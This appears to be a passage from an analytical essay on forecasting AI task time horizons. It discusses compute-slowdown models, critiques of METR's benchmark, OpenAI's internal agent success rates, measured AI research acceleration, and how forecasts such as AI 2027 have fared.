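The extrapolations so far assume that whatever drives the trend will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens if developers can't keep increasing their computing power at the same rate. In their model, a system's horizon Y depends on its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A:

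Y = F(A · C).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^λ.

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and b sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^b. If this rate is to settle down, A^b has to grow as fast as E^λ, so algorithms end up improving at λ/b times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, which gives

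growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/b) · growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales gave a roughly straight line with a similar slope in both families. After allowing for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent with a correction for models trained on too little or too much text for their size. The largest models fell a little below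 the line. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the researchers describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. Compared with the simple trend, this delays a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80 percent by seven years. The delay is longer at 80 percent because more of the growth needed to get there comes after the slowdown starts.

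Horizons have grown faster since then, which changes these dates a lot. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 50 percent horizon reaches a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown doesn't delay it. The slowdown would still delay the Automated Coder. If the 80 percent horizon doubles every 4 months until the start of 2028 and every 8 months after that, it reaches one year in April 2031 instead of September 2029.

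The faster growth is also a problem for the model itself. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown a steady 5-fold a year since 2020, but growth in horizons sped up around 2024. A fixed ratio between the two growth rates can't produce that unless growth in experimental compute sped up as well. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for successful attempts. Developers started with a small amount of this training and could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it uses a large share of total compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, so the essay predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The second-hand figure from November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is still 10-fold growth a year, the same rate the essay predicted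 would end.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on the same hardware. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on this assumption. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

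If that is right, labour matters more than the model allows. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

### From benchmark hours to working hours

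Even a correct forecast of the horizon applies only to the kind of tasks METR uses. Witkin thinks the benchmark is too flawed to support any conclusion about real work. No model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier, more realistic half of the original tasks. Witkin identified 35 of the task families that METR took from HCAST, and 21 had public tasks or solutions that models might have seen in training. The human times come from about three successful attempts per task, by people recruited mainly through METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest, so most of them earned more by working slowly.

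Such flaws would change the growth rate only if they affected short and long tasks differently, and Witkin argues that they probably do. A specialist may be no faster than a contractor at a one-minute task but far faster at a ten-hour one, so the long tasks may be much shorter than METR's figures. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon went from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, doubling about every 4.6 months. If specialists took a fifth as long as contractors on the longest tasks and just as long on the shortest, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 2.4 hours and the doubling time 6.5 months. A one-month horizon would then arrive in June 2029 instead of July 2027.

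The objection could move the date by two years, but the growth would remain. Other errors make growth look slower than it is. METR watched recordings of its participants and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit, which makes short tasks look longer than they are. METR argues that because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, such errors can change the long-run doubling time only slightly. It concedes that they could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

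METR lists many limitations. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks tends to overstate performance on other tasks. In a follow-up study, models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Most projects that take months involve working with other people, which no task in the suite requires. METR therefore can't tell whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone for three years or would need the same feedback from a manager as the person does.

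Data from inside AI companies are more direct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

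These four percentages are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw a logistic curve through the two points for each month, we get these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

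The 50 percent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. The 80 percent horizon barely changed, because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Each curve has only two points, and 80 percent is far above any of the measured rates, so the last row is especially uncertain.

Naam arrives at similar 80 percent horizons, about 16 minutes at OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, and he concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about real work. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if AI improves as fast at real work as it does on the benchmark. Naam thinks it improves much more slowly at real work and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures support this at 80 percent reliability, but barely at 50 percent.

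Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They value agents even though they often fail. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and in a survey the median respondent was willing to give up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. A failed attempt wastes little if someone notices it quickly, so a system with a short 80 percent time horizon can still be useful.

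Estimates of how much AI raises productivity also depend on what one measures. METR's studies of software engineers found at most a tentative speed-up of about 20 percent. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast as before. The employees may have overestimated their gains. Even if they were right about some tasks, a whole project would speed up much less if its other steps took as long as before.

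METR's expenditure horizon tests AI on one real research problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement, though the cost of human work is very uncertain. The Decoder reports that six models each had up to $10,000 per attempt, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. AI was the cheaper choice up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The performance gains are modest for models from a period when benchmark horizons had passed ten hours.

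### How the forecasts have done

METR's original trend was already too slow for Opus 4.6, and it has fallen further behind since. It predicts a time horizon of about 6 hours for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of one work week is between six and seven times as long, a level the original trend would not have reached until April 2028. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI agents would be able to complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. Benchmark results are well ahead of that schedule, but OpenAI's success rate of 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours suggests that performance on everyday work is not.

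The forecast in *AI 2027* at first seemed too fast. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's super-exponential line reached 4 hours by the end of that year. The commenter doubted that any model would get there in time, and none did. Claude Opus 4.5, the record holder that December, had an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, according to Naam. That was only a few months later than the scenario's date, although METR had changed its suite in between. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons are still more than 100 times too long for real research tasks.

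*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The update converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which is 5 months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50 percent.

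This is a large revision to base on one company and an estimate that outsiders can't check. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and at 1.3 the part due to AI would be only about 1.2. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the evidence favours earlier dates but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also asks why METR's report changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.
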